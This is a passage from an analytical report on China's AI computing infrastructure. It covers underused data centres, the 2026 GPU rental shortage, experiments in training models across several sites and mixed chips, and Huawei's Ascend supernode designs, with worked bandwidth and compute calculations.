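| Under 60% in use | AI computing centres, national average | Xia Lixue, in Wang and Yang, June 2026 |
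| Rarely above 20% in use | One customer's GPUs in one line of business | Fang Lei, in Wang and Yang, June 2026 |

The figure for ordinary processors has little bearing on AI training. Xia's average and Fang's estimate could both be right, because Xia's covers whole centres and Fang's covers only chips that customers have already rented. If customers had leased 60% of a centre's chips and kept them busy 20% of the time, only 12% of its capacity would be in use. None of the figures comes from a published nationwide measurement of AI chip use, and Xia and Fang both sell ways to reduce waste. Still, so many sources found unused machines that there was almost certainly a glut.

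Speculative building was a major cause of the idle capacity. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments had counted on state bodies and state-owned firms to become customers. In the procurement documents that Reuters reviewed, state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Over 100 projects collapsed in the 18 months to July 2025, compared with 11 in all of 2023. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's AI data center boom goes bust*, the property slump had increased local officials' need for new investments, and some sites were out of date before they were fully running.

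Many centres had clusters that were too small, or chips that were too mixed, for pre-training, so they often did not suit the customers who had money. Distance was a problem for inference, and the project manager said many western sites still missed the government's target of a 20-millisecond delay in mid-2025. The Strategist adds that these sites had trouble finding skilled staff. A small, remote centre could therefore be unsuitable for both training and chatbots, even if its electricity was cheap.

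The NDRC responded in 2025 by reviewing projects nationwide and barring local governments from small computing projects. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the NDRC also planned to require new centres to meet a minimum utilisation rate and have a purchase agreement, which would require builders to find a customer first.

### Shortage and surplus in 2026

In March 2026, language model use in China exceeded 140 trillion tokens a day, over 1,000 times the level of early 2024, according to the National Data Administration. The GPU rental market, which Tom's Hardware had described as collapsed a year earlier, recovered. Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud said at a conference covered by Yicai that computing rental was up 62% year on year in the first quarter.

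The 48% rise in H100 rents between June and November is probably the best evidence of scarcity, because it's a price customers pay rather than an estimate by an interested party. Forecasts of the gap between demand and supply need more caution. Xie said demand was growing three times as fast as supply, and 中财网 cites analysts who put growth at 417% for demand and 128% for supply. The two ratios are so close that they may have the same origin, and the analysts were recommending companies that rent out computing.

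Tencent's capital spending rose only 3% in 2025, to 79.2 billion yuan, less than it had planned. Martin Lau, the company's president, explained that it had long wanted to buy GPUs but could not get them. Dowson Tong, who runs its cloud business, told the China Securities Journal in June 2026 that Tencent was still short of computing and hoped for more domestic chips in the second half of the year, mainly for inference.

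In *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, Liang (2026) reported in July that parts of the country's lower- and mid-tier capacity remained underused because of incompatible software, weak coordination between supply and demand, and poor scheduling. The credit-rating agency Dagong also found temporary shortages alongside long-term idleness. Zheng adds that machines are overbooked at peak hours and free at night, and that providers do not charge less at night to even out the load.

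A shortage of H100s therefore does little to help the owner of a few hundred older chips. Better scheduling could put some of those chips to use, but only for inference, fine-tuning and small models.

Some reports of "vacancy" refer to empty data-centre space rather than idle chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, tracked more than 1,000 data-centre facilities in China and found high vacancy alongside a shortage of AI capacity. They attribute this to the industry's history of renting space to many small customers, whereas American operators had long built for a few very large ones. Empty halls have no computing to pool until a company obtains chips to fill them.

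### Where the leading developers train

Leading Chinese developers rent a great deal, so it is easy to overstate their use of public pools. A company may rent only a building and fill it with its own servers, or rent the servers too. Either way, it can have the machines to itself for months or years. The landlord may also be state-owned. Everlyn and colleagues estimate that the state telecom carriers own a third of China's data-centre capacity.

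By the same estimate, ByteDance occupies about a fifth of all delivered data-centre capacity in the country and rents nearly all of it. Most of this is wholesale space, which tenants normally equip themselves. Lin and colleagues' study of training jobs at ByteDance also describes a cluster where the company's own teams queue to run jobs. This suggests that ByteDance runs a private computing system inside other companies' buildings.

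Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent a combined $20 billion on capital investment in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier, and each spent more cash than its operations brought in. According to Tong, Tencent pools its own capacity internally, sharing it among model training, inference, data labelling and video processing. The big companies also rent capacity abroad, and Everlyn and colleagues expect those leases to approach 4 gigawatts by 2029, excluding hundreds of thousands of GPUs rented from Western clouds.

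DeepSeek designed the network of the cluster on which it trained V3, which points to a machine under its own control.

MiniMax, a start-up known for its consumer apps, is the clearest case of a developer that relies on others' machines. It has no training clusters of its own, according to its prospectus, as reported in ChinaTalk's *Zhipu and MiniMax IPO*. Instead, it has used a series of cloud suppliers, some Chinese and some in Singapore. The prospectus identifies them only by letter, so one or more could be a state carrier, but MiniMax has a commercial contract with each.

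Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, also buys computing as a service. It spent nearly 1.6 billion yuan on research and development in the first half of 2025, and more than 70% of that went on computing services, according to Jiemian's *China's Zhipu AI debuts in Hong Kong*. Shenzhen's maximum annual voucher would have covered less than 1% of this computing bill of over 1.1 billion yuan.

Damien Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?*, suggests that China's big technology companies rely on state-backed data centres as much as on their own. He offers this as a possible reason why the largest American companies outspend the four largest Chinese ones on AI infrastructure by about eight to one. This could well be true of buildings and power supply, but the firm-by-firm evidence suggests that leading models are trained on dedicated capacity, whoever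 owns the building. Chip shortages, which Tencent blames for its low spending in 2025, would also explain at least part of the spending gap.

### State coordination or the market

One argument for state coordination is that data centres have many owners, and no single owner gains much by adopting a common format for describing its machines, even though every customer would gain if they all did. A public register can also show planners where chips sit unused before they approve another project. The building boom strengthens the case for coordination, because each province had reasons to build even when the country as a whole had too much capacity. According to The Strategist, Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really had to develop AI and computing.

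The same history also supports the opposite view, since officials chose many of the sites that later stood empty. Fang argues that customers should decide how to combine capacity from different providers because they care most about the cost. Competition among providers would then lower prices, while the state supplied the underlying infrastructure. He cites a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing, whose annual rent fell in two years from perhaps more than a million yuan to between 200,000 and 300,000. Cheaper lines let customers choose among more sites without a central body assigning the work.

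Scheduling is also harder than the comparison with a power grid suggests. Tong supports scheduling when computing is scarce, but he calls matching jobs to suitable machines a very complex optimisation problem. A job's data may be in the south while the free chips are in the north, and its requirements change from one stage to the next. The operators of a national platform don't have these details, which the developer usually knows.

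Official language has moved towards the market. In June 2025 Chen Yili, deputy chief engineer at CAICT, told a conference that "everything will be handed over to our cloud" for organisation and scheduling. On 18 June 2026 the NDRC's spokesperson, Li Chao, said market forces would play a decisive role in building the network, while the commission would strengthen coordination and provide policy guidance (Zhang, 2026, *China to accelerate construction of computing power network*). Chen works for the industry ministry's institute and Li for the planning commission, so some of the difference may be between agencies rather than over time. But according to People's Daily's overseas edition, Li also promised better monitoring and "market-based scheduling", which leaves much less for a central dispatcher to do.

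In practice the state would still influence where customers go. It owns the carriers and pays part of the power bill for centres with domestic chips, and its city governments pay up to 60% of some customers' contracts. A start-up in Shenzhen might pass over the cheapest suitable cluster, in Inner Mongolia, because it doesn't accept the city's vouchers and another supplier does.

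## Can one model be trained across several sites or several kinds of chip?

A developer whose training run is too big for any available cluster can try to spread it over several. Chinese engineers have tested this over as much as 500 kilometres of fibre and with four kinds of chip in one run. In the largest case, a team trained a 100-billion-parameter model on up to nine clusters for 33 days. Most of the other experiments tested speed, and none of the runs has a clear public link to a leading Chinese model.

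The usual reason to train a model across several sites is that it needs more chips than one site can easily support. Purple Mountain Laboratories (2025), a network research institute in Nanjing, argues in a white paper on cross-site training that putting 10,000 or 100,000 chips in a single cluster strains technology, energy supply and supporting facilities. Connecting existing data centres doesn't solve this by itself, because chips training the same model must exchange data throughout the process.

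### What the link has to carry

Suppose two sites, each with 5,000 chips, together train a model with 100 billion parameters, all of them active. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes half of every batch, and the sites then combine their gradients. At two bytes per parameter, the gradients take up 200 gigabytes. A 400-gigabit-per-second link carries 50 gigabytes per second, so each site needs 4 seconds to send its gradients to the other.

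If each step covers 8 million tokens and each chip delivers 120 trillion useful operations per second (120 TFLOPS), the computing time is:

6 × 10¹¹ × 8 × 10⁶ = 4.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

4.8 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (10,000 × 1.2 × 10¹⁴) = 4 seconds

If the chips wait for the exchange, each step takes 8 seconds instead of 4. One site working alone would also need 8 seconds, so adding the second site would not make training faster.

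A link of this size is realistic. China Mobile's 400G backbone reaches more than 135 cities, with some sections at 800G or 1.2T, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *Intelligent Computing Leadership, Computing Power Network Collaboration, and Green, Low-Carbon Development* (2025). But 5,000 chips have to share the link, and 400 gigabits per second is only as much as a single H800's network card can carry.

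Distance also adds delay, because light takes about 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of fibre. The delay hardly matters for one 4-second transfer, but it rules out tensor parallelism between sites, which splits individual layers and requires two exchanges per layer in the forward pass alone. A 96-layer model would need 192 exchanges. Over 120 kilometres, these would add more than a tenth of a second to every pass, and a training step can contain dozens of passes. *Improving training time and GPU utilization in geo-distributed language model training* (2024) concludes that data and pipeline parallelism, which need far less bandwidth, are the better candidates.

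### Hiding and shrinking the traffic

One remedy is to send gradients while the chips are still computing. ByteDance does this inside a single cluster. *AsyncHZP* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which starts combining a layer's gradients in the background as soon as the backward pass has produced them.

In the example above, the backward pass takes about 2.7 of the 4 seconds of computation. If the sites start sending gradients as soon as the backward pass begins, the step takes about 5.3 seconds instead of 8. With an 800-gigabit link, the exchange could overlap completely with the backward pass. These are best cases, because developers often process a batch in several rounds and add up the gradients, so the totals are ready only in the last round. Engineers at the fibre maker Corning also warn in *Modeling the Impact of Fiber Latency on Compute-Communication Overlap*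 (2026) that delay over tens to hundreds of kilometres can significantly reduce the overlap.

Another remedy is to put different layers of the model at different sites, which is a form of pipeline parallelism. The sites then exchange the intermediate results for each token rather than gradients. *CrossPipe* (2025) finds this the most feasible way to span data centres. The reduction in traffic can be modest. If the model represents each token internally with 8,192 two-byte numbers, a step of 8 million tokens sends about 131 gigabytes in each direction, compared with 200 gigabytes of gradients. The main advantage is that this traffic is spread over the whole step, so it is easier to overlap with computation.

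A pipeline can still stall. In the standard schedule, each stage alternates between a forward pass for one small part of the batch and a backward pass for another, and a late result from the other site delays everything behind it. *GeoPipe* lets the earlier stages run extra forward passes in advance, so that they have work to do while they wait. The delay this hides is:

hidden delay = extra passes × (forward time + backward time) ÷ 2

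If a forward pass takes 100 milliseconds and a backward pass 200, two extra passes hide 300 milliseconds of delay. This takes more memory because the chips must keep the intermediate results of every extra pass. *GeoPipe* tested the method on 64 Ascend chips, with 120 kilometres of fibre between sites. The method cut the share of time that chips were idle by up to 79% and made steps about 9% faster. Both figures compare two ways of training across sites, so they don't measure how much the distance slowed training.

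Developers can also compress the gradients. Sending them at 4 bits instead of 16 would cut the transfer in the example from 4 seconds to 1. A low-rank approximation compresses them more by replacing a large table of gradients with two much thinner tables whose product is close to the original. But compression introduces errors, and *DiLoCoX* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) states that none of the main methods compresses gradients more than tenfold on its own without making the model learn less well.

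### Exchanging only every few hundred steps

Local-update methods save much more by letting each site train alone for many steps. The best known is DiLoCo, which researchers at Google developed. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out the algorithm, which repeats the following cycle with M sites:

1. Every site starts from the same parameters, θ.
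2. Site m trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, using an ordinary optimiser, and arrives at θₘ.
3. The site calculates how far its copy has moved, Δₘ = θ − θₘ.
4. The sites exchange these differences and average them: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient and updates θ. It usually has momentum, which means that it carries over part of its earlier updates.
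6. Every site replaces its copy with the new θ.

Exchanging updates every H steps instead of every step cuts total traffic by a factor of H. If the two sites in the example exchanged updates every 100 steps, they would spend 4 seconds communicating for every 400 seconds of computing, or 1%. With exchanges every 500 steps, a 10-gigabit line would add only 8% to the computing time.

The resulting model is somewhat worse, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and their average differs slightly from the model that joint training would have produced. Charles and colleagues measured this drop in quality with an exchange every 30 steps. The table gives the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, for ordinary data-parallel training and the percentage change with DiLoCo.

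| Parameters | Ordinary loss | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 3.485 | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | 2.653 | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | 2.326 | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty grows with the number of copies and shrinks as models get larger. With two copies, it disappears at 2.4 billion parameters, partly because the outer optimiser improves training even when there is only one copy. A developer would need about a quarter more computing to offset a 1.1% increase in loss, judging by how much the loss from ordinary training fell between the 1.3-billion and 2.4-billion-parameter models.

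Later versions of DiLoCo reduce the remaining waits. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) sends the model in pieces while training continues, and it matched ordinary training at 1 billion parameters with an exchange every 30 steps. With an exchange every 100 steps, it did slightly worse on small models, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), also from Google, lets groups of chips train without waiting for one another. Each group sends updates to a central server, which combines those that arrive within a short window. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens by eight such groups averaged 69.8 on text tests, compared with 70.1 for ordinary training.

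The largest models in these Google experiments had 10 billion parameters, about a fifth as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses for each token. A developer who used the method to train a leading model would therefore be relying on results from much smaller models.

A Chinese test reached 107 billion parameters but was very short. Qi, Zhu and their colleagues, most of them at a China Mobile subsidiary in Suzhou, combined all four remedies. They divided the model into pipeline stages, began with 125 local steps between exchanges, compressed the updates, and sent each set during the next round of local training. They needed so much compression because, by their calculation, three clusters exchanging updates for a 100-billion-parameter model at four bytes per parameter would have to move 533 gigabytes each time. That would take 1.18 hours at 1 gigabit per second, while 500 one-second training steps would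 take only about 8 minutes.

The team used 160 Nvidia A800s and limited the network in software to imitate a slow line between sites. Training ran 357 times as fast as the ordinary method on the same slow network. This is a weak comparison, since nobody would train a model of that size in the ordinary way at 1 gigabit per second. The system processed 3,728 tokens per second, using about 5% of the chips' rated speed. At that rate, processing 1 trillion tokens would take more than eight years.

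After 4,000 steps the loss was 4.20, compared with 3.90 for ordinary training. Qi and colleagues call the difference negligible, but it means the probability the model gave the correct next token was, on a geometric average, about a quarter lower. The run was too short to show whether the gap would have closed.

### Trials between Chinese data centres

China's telecom operators instead keep the exchange at every step and provide much faster links. In one trial, China Telecom trained a 175-billion-parameter model with GPT-3's design on 1,024 GPUs over 120 kilometres of fibre in Tianjin. Training reached over 95% of single-site speed with both pipeline and data parallelism, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster*. A second trial used a 177-billion-parameter model and the same number of GPUs over 500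 kilometres of fibre. It reached 97% to 99% of single-site speed, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*.

These are the operator's own figures, but a paper by engineers at China Telecom and Huawei supports them. *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a 3% performance loss with 1,024 GPUs in two data centres 120 kilometres apart.

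China Telecom reached the 500 kilometres of fibre by looping the signal between Wuqing in Tianjin and Yinghai in Beijing, which are less than 100 kilometres apart. A loop reproduces the delay and weakening of a long line, so it is a fair test of the optics but a less complete test of running two distant sites together.

The number of chips limits the result more. The link in the 500-kilometre trial carried 3.2 terabits per second, eight times as much as in the worked example, and could send the model's gradients in about 0.9 seconds. At the batch size and chip speed of the example, 1,024 chips would need 69 seconds to compute a step, so the exchange would add only about 1% to the step time even if it didn't overlap with the computing. With 10,000 chips, computing would take about 7 seconds and the exchange would add 12%. With 100,000 chips, the exchange would take longer than the computing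 unless the developer enlarged the batch. The trials therefore show that the link works, but not that two very large clusters could share it as efficiently.

Reliability is another difficulty. In the 120-kilometre trial, losing a single 800-gigabit wavelength could cut computing efficiency by more than 40%, and a break of over 100 milliseconds could stop training. China Telecom addressed this by rerouting traffic within 50 milliseconds. A developer would have to pay for that protection as well as for the fibre.

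Some customers want to split a training run to keep their data confidential. Developing Telecoms' *China Mobile completes first test of remote storage and computing via HIC-OTN* reports that China Mobile and Huawei tested an arrangement in Wuhan in which a customer's data stays on local storage while the computing takes place over a 240-kilometre link. The two sites don't need to be the same size, and the slow link may be acceptable if the alternative is not training on the data at all.

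The most ambitious description concerns CENI, an experimental network that spans 40 cities. Gizmodo (2025), drawing on Chinese state media, described it as a computing pool 2,000 kilometres wide that lets distant centres work as one system. The Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025) quotes Liu Yunjie as saying that training a model with around 100 billion parameters takes more than 500,000 rounds and that each takes about 16 seconds on CENI, which implies a run of at least 93 days. These figures describe what the network could do. Its best-documented result is the transfer of 72 terabytes over 1,000 kilometres, which Tom's Hardware covered. Moving a large dataset once is much easier than synchronising a model hundreds of thousands of times.

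### Mixing chips in one run

Even at a single site, a cluster may contain several kinds of chip because its owner bought them at different times or could not get enough of one kind. Giving every chip the same amount of work is the simplest way to combine them, but it leaves the fast chips idle until the slow ones finish.

In *H2*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 100-billion-parameter model on mixtures of four chips, labelled A to D. Chip D had 1.5 to 2 times the rated speed of Nvidia's A100 but only 32 gigabytes of memory. In clusters of 256 identical chips, it processed 99.5 tokens per second. Chip A, which had a lower rated speed than the A100 but 96 gigabytes of memory, processed 136.9. Chip D was slower because its small memory forced it to keep some data in the server's main memory and to communicate more.

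The chips also calculate slightly differently, because each maker chooses its own order for adding numbers, and the order affects the rounding. The team at Shanghai AI Laboratory trained a 20-billion-parameter model for 300 steps on each chip and compared the loss with that on an A100. The average deviation ranged from 0.4% to 1.2%, within the team's limit of 1.5%. Early training is therefore nearly the same on each chip, but small differences could still build up over hundreds of thousands of steps.

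Each maker's communication library works only with that maker's chips, so the team wrote a common library that moves data directly from one chip's memory to another's. This cut the average delay to about a tenth of what it is when data takes the ordinary route through the server's processor.

*H2* gives each pipeline stage a single kind of chip. Chips with large memories take the early stages, which have to store more unfinished work, and faster chips can take more layers. One illustration divides an 18-layer model into stages of eight, six and four layers. A program measures each chip's speed and searches for the best division, which took no more than about 12 seconds. On a mixture of 1,408 chips, an equal division made each training step 26% longer than the uneven one.

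Tang and colleagues compared the speed of each mixed cluster with the combined speed of its chips when each kind trained separately. A cluster of 1,024 chips of four kinds reached 104% of that total, and one of 768 chips of three kinds reached 109%. A mixture can exceed 100% because each chip gets the part of the model that suits it. But these results required batches three or four times as large as in the separate runs. With the original batch of 2 million tokens, the mixtures reached 77% and 90%. Some of that loss comes from spreading a fixed batch over more chips, which would also make a cluster of identical chips less efficient.

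*HETHUB* (2024) had already used the same basic design on a smaller scale. It combined AMD chips with another kind in a cluster of 768 chips, and pipeline stages connected the two groups over ordinary Ethernet.

Mixing chips across separate clusters is harder, because the slow links make a poor division of work delay training more. Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), who developed the *HetAuto* system at the University of Hong Kong and the delivery company Meituan, measured training steps of 9.5 seconds in one cluster, 14.9 across two and 29.7 across four. A better schedule made steps 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast as the standard pipeline, which would recover much of the lost time. The best settings also differed by chip. In a test on 16 devices, Nvidia's A100 was fastest without tensor parallelism, which splits each layer across chips, while Huawei's Ascend A2 was fastest with each layer split across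 four.

Local updates avoid much of this difficulty. Each cluster can use one kind of chip and whatever settings suit it, and the clusters only have to exchange parameters. The remaining problem is that the clusters finish their local steps at different times.

### A production run on nine clusters

The most substantial Chinese run, described in *Di-PS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used this approach to train a 100-billion-parameter model on up to nine clusters with more than 10,000 accelerators. The paper calls every accelerator an NPU, even Nvidia's, so the term does not show that the chips were domestic. Speed per accelerator, calculated from each cluster's total, varied by more than a factor of two.

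| Cluster type | Clusters | Chips in each | 16-bit TFLOPS per chip | Failures in 33 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1,024 | 370 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 896 | 370 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1,472 | 224 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 448 | 512 | 2 |
| E | 1 | 2,176 | 220 | 31 |

Each cluster trained its own copy of the model and exchanged updates with a central server without waiting for the others, so a slow link delayed only the cluster using it. The central server also helped isolate failures in Cluster E, which was new and broke down almost daily, so that they need not stop all 10,000 chips.

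When clusters work at their own pace, a slow cluster sends updates based on a version of the model that the others have already changed. In tests with a 1-billion-parameter model on four emulated clusters, a simple version of this method failed to converge. *Di-PS* compares each new update with earlier ones and gives it less weight if it looks abnormal. With this adjustment, training remained stable when the clusters' speeds differed by up to 40%.

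According to Li and colleagues, coordination added less than 6% to each cluster's training time. The total overhead was higher if the nine separately trained copies also learned less from each token, as in the experiments by Charles and colleagues. The evidence that the method preserves quality comes from controlled tests, not from a comparison with a second 100-billion-parameter model trained in one place.

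This run was much larger than a demonstration, though. If all nine clusters had run throughout the 33 days at 35% utilisation, they would have performed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. The real total was probably lower because clusters joined and left during the run. A Chinese developer with several medium-sized clusters can therefore train a large model on them, but it is still unclear whether that model would match one of the same size trained on a single good cluster.

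## How are domestic chips joined into a machine large enough for training?

Chinese manufacturers first link dozens to thousands of accelerators into a supernode, which software can treat almost as one computer, and then connect supernodes through a slower network to form a cluster. By September 2026, Huawei had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes. The server maker Sugon says its Zhengzhou cluster has 100,000 domestic accelerator cards, but the largest language-model training run it has reported there used about a tenth of them.

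### The chips

Huawei's flagship accelerator of 2024, the Ascend 910C, has two identical pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the chip is rated at 752 TFLOPS for 16-bit arithmetic, about three quarters of the H100's rating, and has 128 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80.

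Its successors, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, share one die design. The 950PR has cheaper memory and is meant for reading users' prompts and running recommendation systems, while the 950DT has faster memory and is meant for training models and generating answers. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, announced both in a 2025 speech, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*.

Xu also compared a planned Huawei supernode with the NVL144, which Nvidia planned to launch in the second half of 2026. Huawei's machine would have 56.8 times as many chips and 6.7 times the computing speed. These ratios imply that each Nvidia GPU performs about 8.3 PFLOPS at 8 bits, compared with 1 PFLOPS for a 950DT. Nvidia counts each of the two dies in a package as a GPU here, so a whole package would be nearly 17 times as fast as a 950DT.

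Sugon's scaleX cluster, another Chinese design, has 10,240 cards and a total speed of over 5 EFLOPS, according to 李 (2025), in *国产万卡超集群真机亮相 中科曙光发布scaleX系统*. That is about 0.5 PFLOPS per card, at an unstated precision.

| Chip | 16-bit PFLOPS | 8-bit PFLOPS | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Links to other chips, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.75 | 1.5 (integers only) | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 0.8 TB/s |
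| Huawei Ascend 950PR | – | 1 | – | – | 2 TB/s |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | – | 1 | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | 2 TB/s |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 | 2 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |
| GPU in Nvidia's NVL144 | – | about 8.3 | – | – | about 1.8 TB/s |

The 950DT may train more slowly than the chip it replaces. Xu projected that a supernode of 8,192 950DTs would train 17 times as fast as one with 384 910Cs. It would have 21 times as many chips, so each 950DT would do about 20% less work than a 910C. A likely reason is that the 950DT is slower at 16-bit calculations. Most accelerators run half as fast in 16 bits as in 8, and if the 950DT does too, its 16-bit speed is 0.5 PFLOPS, a third below the 910C's. Huawei improved the memory and the links, and added 8-bit floating-point support, which the 910C lacks.

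Hygon, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlun chip business and Moore Threads also design training chips, and Hygon's are in the Zhengzhou cluster. Rated speed would only partly indicate how well any of these chips trains a model, as the tests by Tang and colleagues showed. Energy use matters too, but Xu gave no power figures for the 950 chips.

### More chips with stronger links

In the 2025 speech, Xu said Huawei had concentrated on connecting more chips because it lacked access to advanced manufacturing processes. In 2026 he said that only supernodes and clusters could overcome the limits of Chinese chip manufacturing, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Expands Global AI Push With Super-Node Launch at MWC 2026* (2026). He also conceded that a single Ascend chip still lags behind Nvidia's and that the software ecosystems differ, according to Yicai Global's *China's Huawei to Debut Flagship Supernode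 at WAIC* (2026).

A developer using slower chips has to divide the same model among more of them, so the links between chips need to be faster. In ordinary clusters, developers usually keep the most frequent data exchanges, such as those in tensor parallelism, inside one eight-chip server, where the links are fastest. A supernode extends these fast links to hundreds or thousands of chips.

Huawei gives its chips a lot of link bandwidth relative to their computing speed. By Xu's ratios, a 950DT has slightly more link bandwidth than a GPU in the NVL144 but only an eighth of its computing speed, so it has about nine times as much bandwidth for each unit of arithmetic. Some models need less than this. By DeepSeek's rule, its V4-Pro model needs about 160 gigabytes per second for each PFLOPS that a chip sustains, and a 950DT can send about 1,000. The extra bandwidth is useful mainly for splitting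 layers across many chips or for models that communicate more.

The strategy is expensive, and using cheap chips doesn't necessarily change that, because every extra chip also needs power, cooling, cabinet space and connections to the others. Yang Lin, an analyst at Guotai Haitong Securities, says in *探访国家超算互联网核心节点*, a China Securities Journal report (杨, 2026), that this supporting equipment now costs more than the accelerators in a 100,000-card cluster.

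Other Chinese companies have taken the same approach. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, almost every computing vendor showed a supernode, including Sugon, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and the chip designer MetaX (杨, 2026, *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*).

### Inside CloudMatrix384

In March 2025, Huawei began delivering the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, a supernode with up to 384 Ascend 910C chips. Customers rent a version called CloudMatrix384 through Huawei's cloud. It consists of 48 servers in 12 racks, with another four racks for switches. Each server has eight 910Cs, four of Huawei's Kunpeng general-purpose processors and seven switch chips.

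The switches form two layers. The seven chips in each server make up the first. The second has 112 switch chips in seven groups of 16, one group for each of the seven chips in a server. Every first-layer chip has a 28-gigabyte-per-second link to each of the 16 chips in its group, so the links leaving a server can carry:

7 × 16 × 28 = 3,136 gigabytes per second

The server's eight accelerators can each send 392 gigabytes per second, or 3,136 in total, which equals the capacity of the server's links to the second layer of switches. All eight can therefore send data to other servers at full speed at the same time, and a message crosses at most three switch chips. This takes 5,376 links between the servers and the second layer. Xu says copper cables can connect at most two racks, so a network across 16 racks has to rely mainly on optical fibre.

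Zuo and colleagues measured how much speed a chip loses when it communicates with another server. The loss is small enough that developers can almost ignore the server boundary. One 910C die reads another's memory at 167 gigabytes per second within a server and 164 between servers. The delay for a small message rises from 1.2 to 1.9 microseconds.

CloudMatrix384 is rated at 384 × 752 TFLOPS, or 289 PFLOPS, at 16 bits, which Xu rounds up to 300. About 292 H100s would have the same rating. CloudMatrix384 has 49 terabytes of accelerator memory, about twice as much as those H100s.

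A separate network connects supernodes to each other at 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) per second for each accelerator, about an eighth of the speed inside a supernode. A developer who trains on 10,000 chips therefore still has to divide the model so that the heaviest traffic stays within each 384-chip supernode.

Zuo and colleagues tested the machine on inference by running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model of the same design as DeepSeek-V3, with one expert on each of 320 dies. Each accelerator processed 6,688 prompt tokens per second or generated 1,943 answer tokens per second. The links can evidently carry the traffic between experts, which training also produces. Training also requires a backward pass, an exchange of gradients and weeks of operation without serious interruption, which these tests did not cover.

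Huawei had deployed over 300 of these supernodes by September 2025. A year later it had deployed over 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026).

### From 8,192 chips to half a million

The next supernode, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger according to its specifications. Its full configuration would hold 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 128 cabinets, with 32 more cabinets for communications, and occupy 1,000 square metres. Each chip would deliver 1 PFLOPS at 8-bit precision, for a total of about 8 EFLOPS.

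Connecting so many cabinets was difficult because copper links don't reach far enough and ordinary optical links fail too often. Huawei uses electrical connections inside each cabinet and optical ones between cabinets. Xu said its engineers had redesigned the optical parts and made the system detect a fault and switch to another path within about 100 nanoseconds, so that brief breaks don't disrupt the software. By his account, these changes made the optical links 100 times more reliable and extended their range to over 200 metres. He said the engineers had also cut the delay between chips in different cabinets from about 3 microseconds to 2.1.

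The machine Huawei has actually shown is an eighth of that size, with 1,024 cards in 16 compute cabinets, and delivers 1 EFLOPS at 8 bits. Huawei Cloud planned to start renting it out in China on 30 September 2026 and abroad on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). The machine's advertised 256 terabytes of shared memory works out to 250 gigabytes per card. A 950DT has only 144 gigabytes, so the total must include memory attached to the general-purpose processors.

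The first cluster with 950DT chips began operating in mid-November. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts its cost at 1 billion yuan and says it will serve foreign customers. Neither this project nor the cloud service shows that a supernode with 8,192 chips is running anywhere.

Huawei's largest design, the Atlas 950 SuperCluster, would join 64 full-size supernodes. The arithmetic behind its advertised speed is correct:

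64 × 8,192 = 524,288 chips

524,288 × 1 PFLOPS ≈ 524 EFLOPS at 8 bits

At 17% of that rating, the share DeepSeek achieved when it trained V3, the SuperCluster would complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 13 days, but it would need more than 10,000 cabinets. If its 16-bit speed is half its 8-bit speed, one SuperCluster would equal about 14% of the AI computing capacity China reported in March 2026. Xu said it would have 2.5 times as many processors as Colossus, the cluster run by the American company xAI, and 1.3 times its computing power, so each Huawei chip would contribute about half as much as one of xAI's.

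The SuperCluster's 64 supernodes would communicate over a separate cluster network, which can run on ordinary Ethernet switches. It is therefore a conventional cluster with unusually large nodes, although Xu described its half-million chips as working "as one machine".

Huawei may already be moving towards smaller supernodes. In 2025 it planned one with 15,488 of its next chip, the Ascend 960. The design it presented in September 2026 has 4,096, with the same rated speed as 8,192 of the 950DTs. Huawei has also moved the chip's release from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year for one version and the third quarter for the other. Halving the number of chips needed for a given speed would ease several problems of large machines.

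### What gets harder with size

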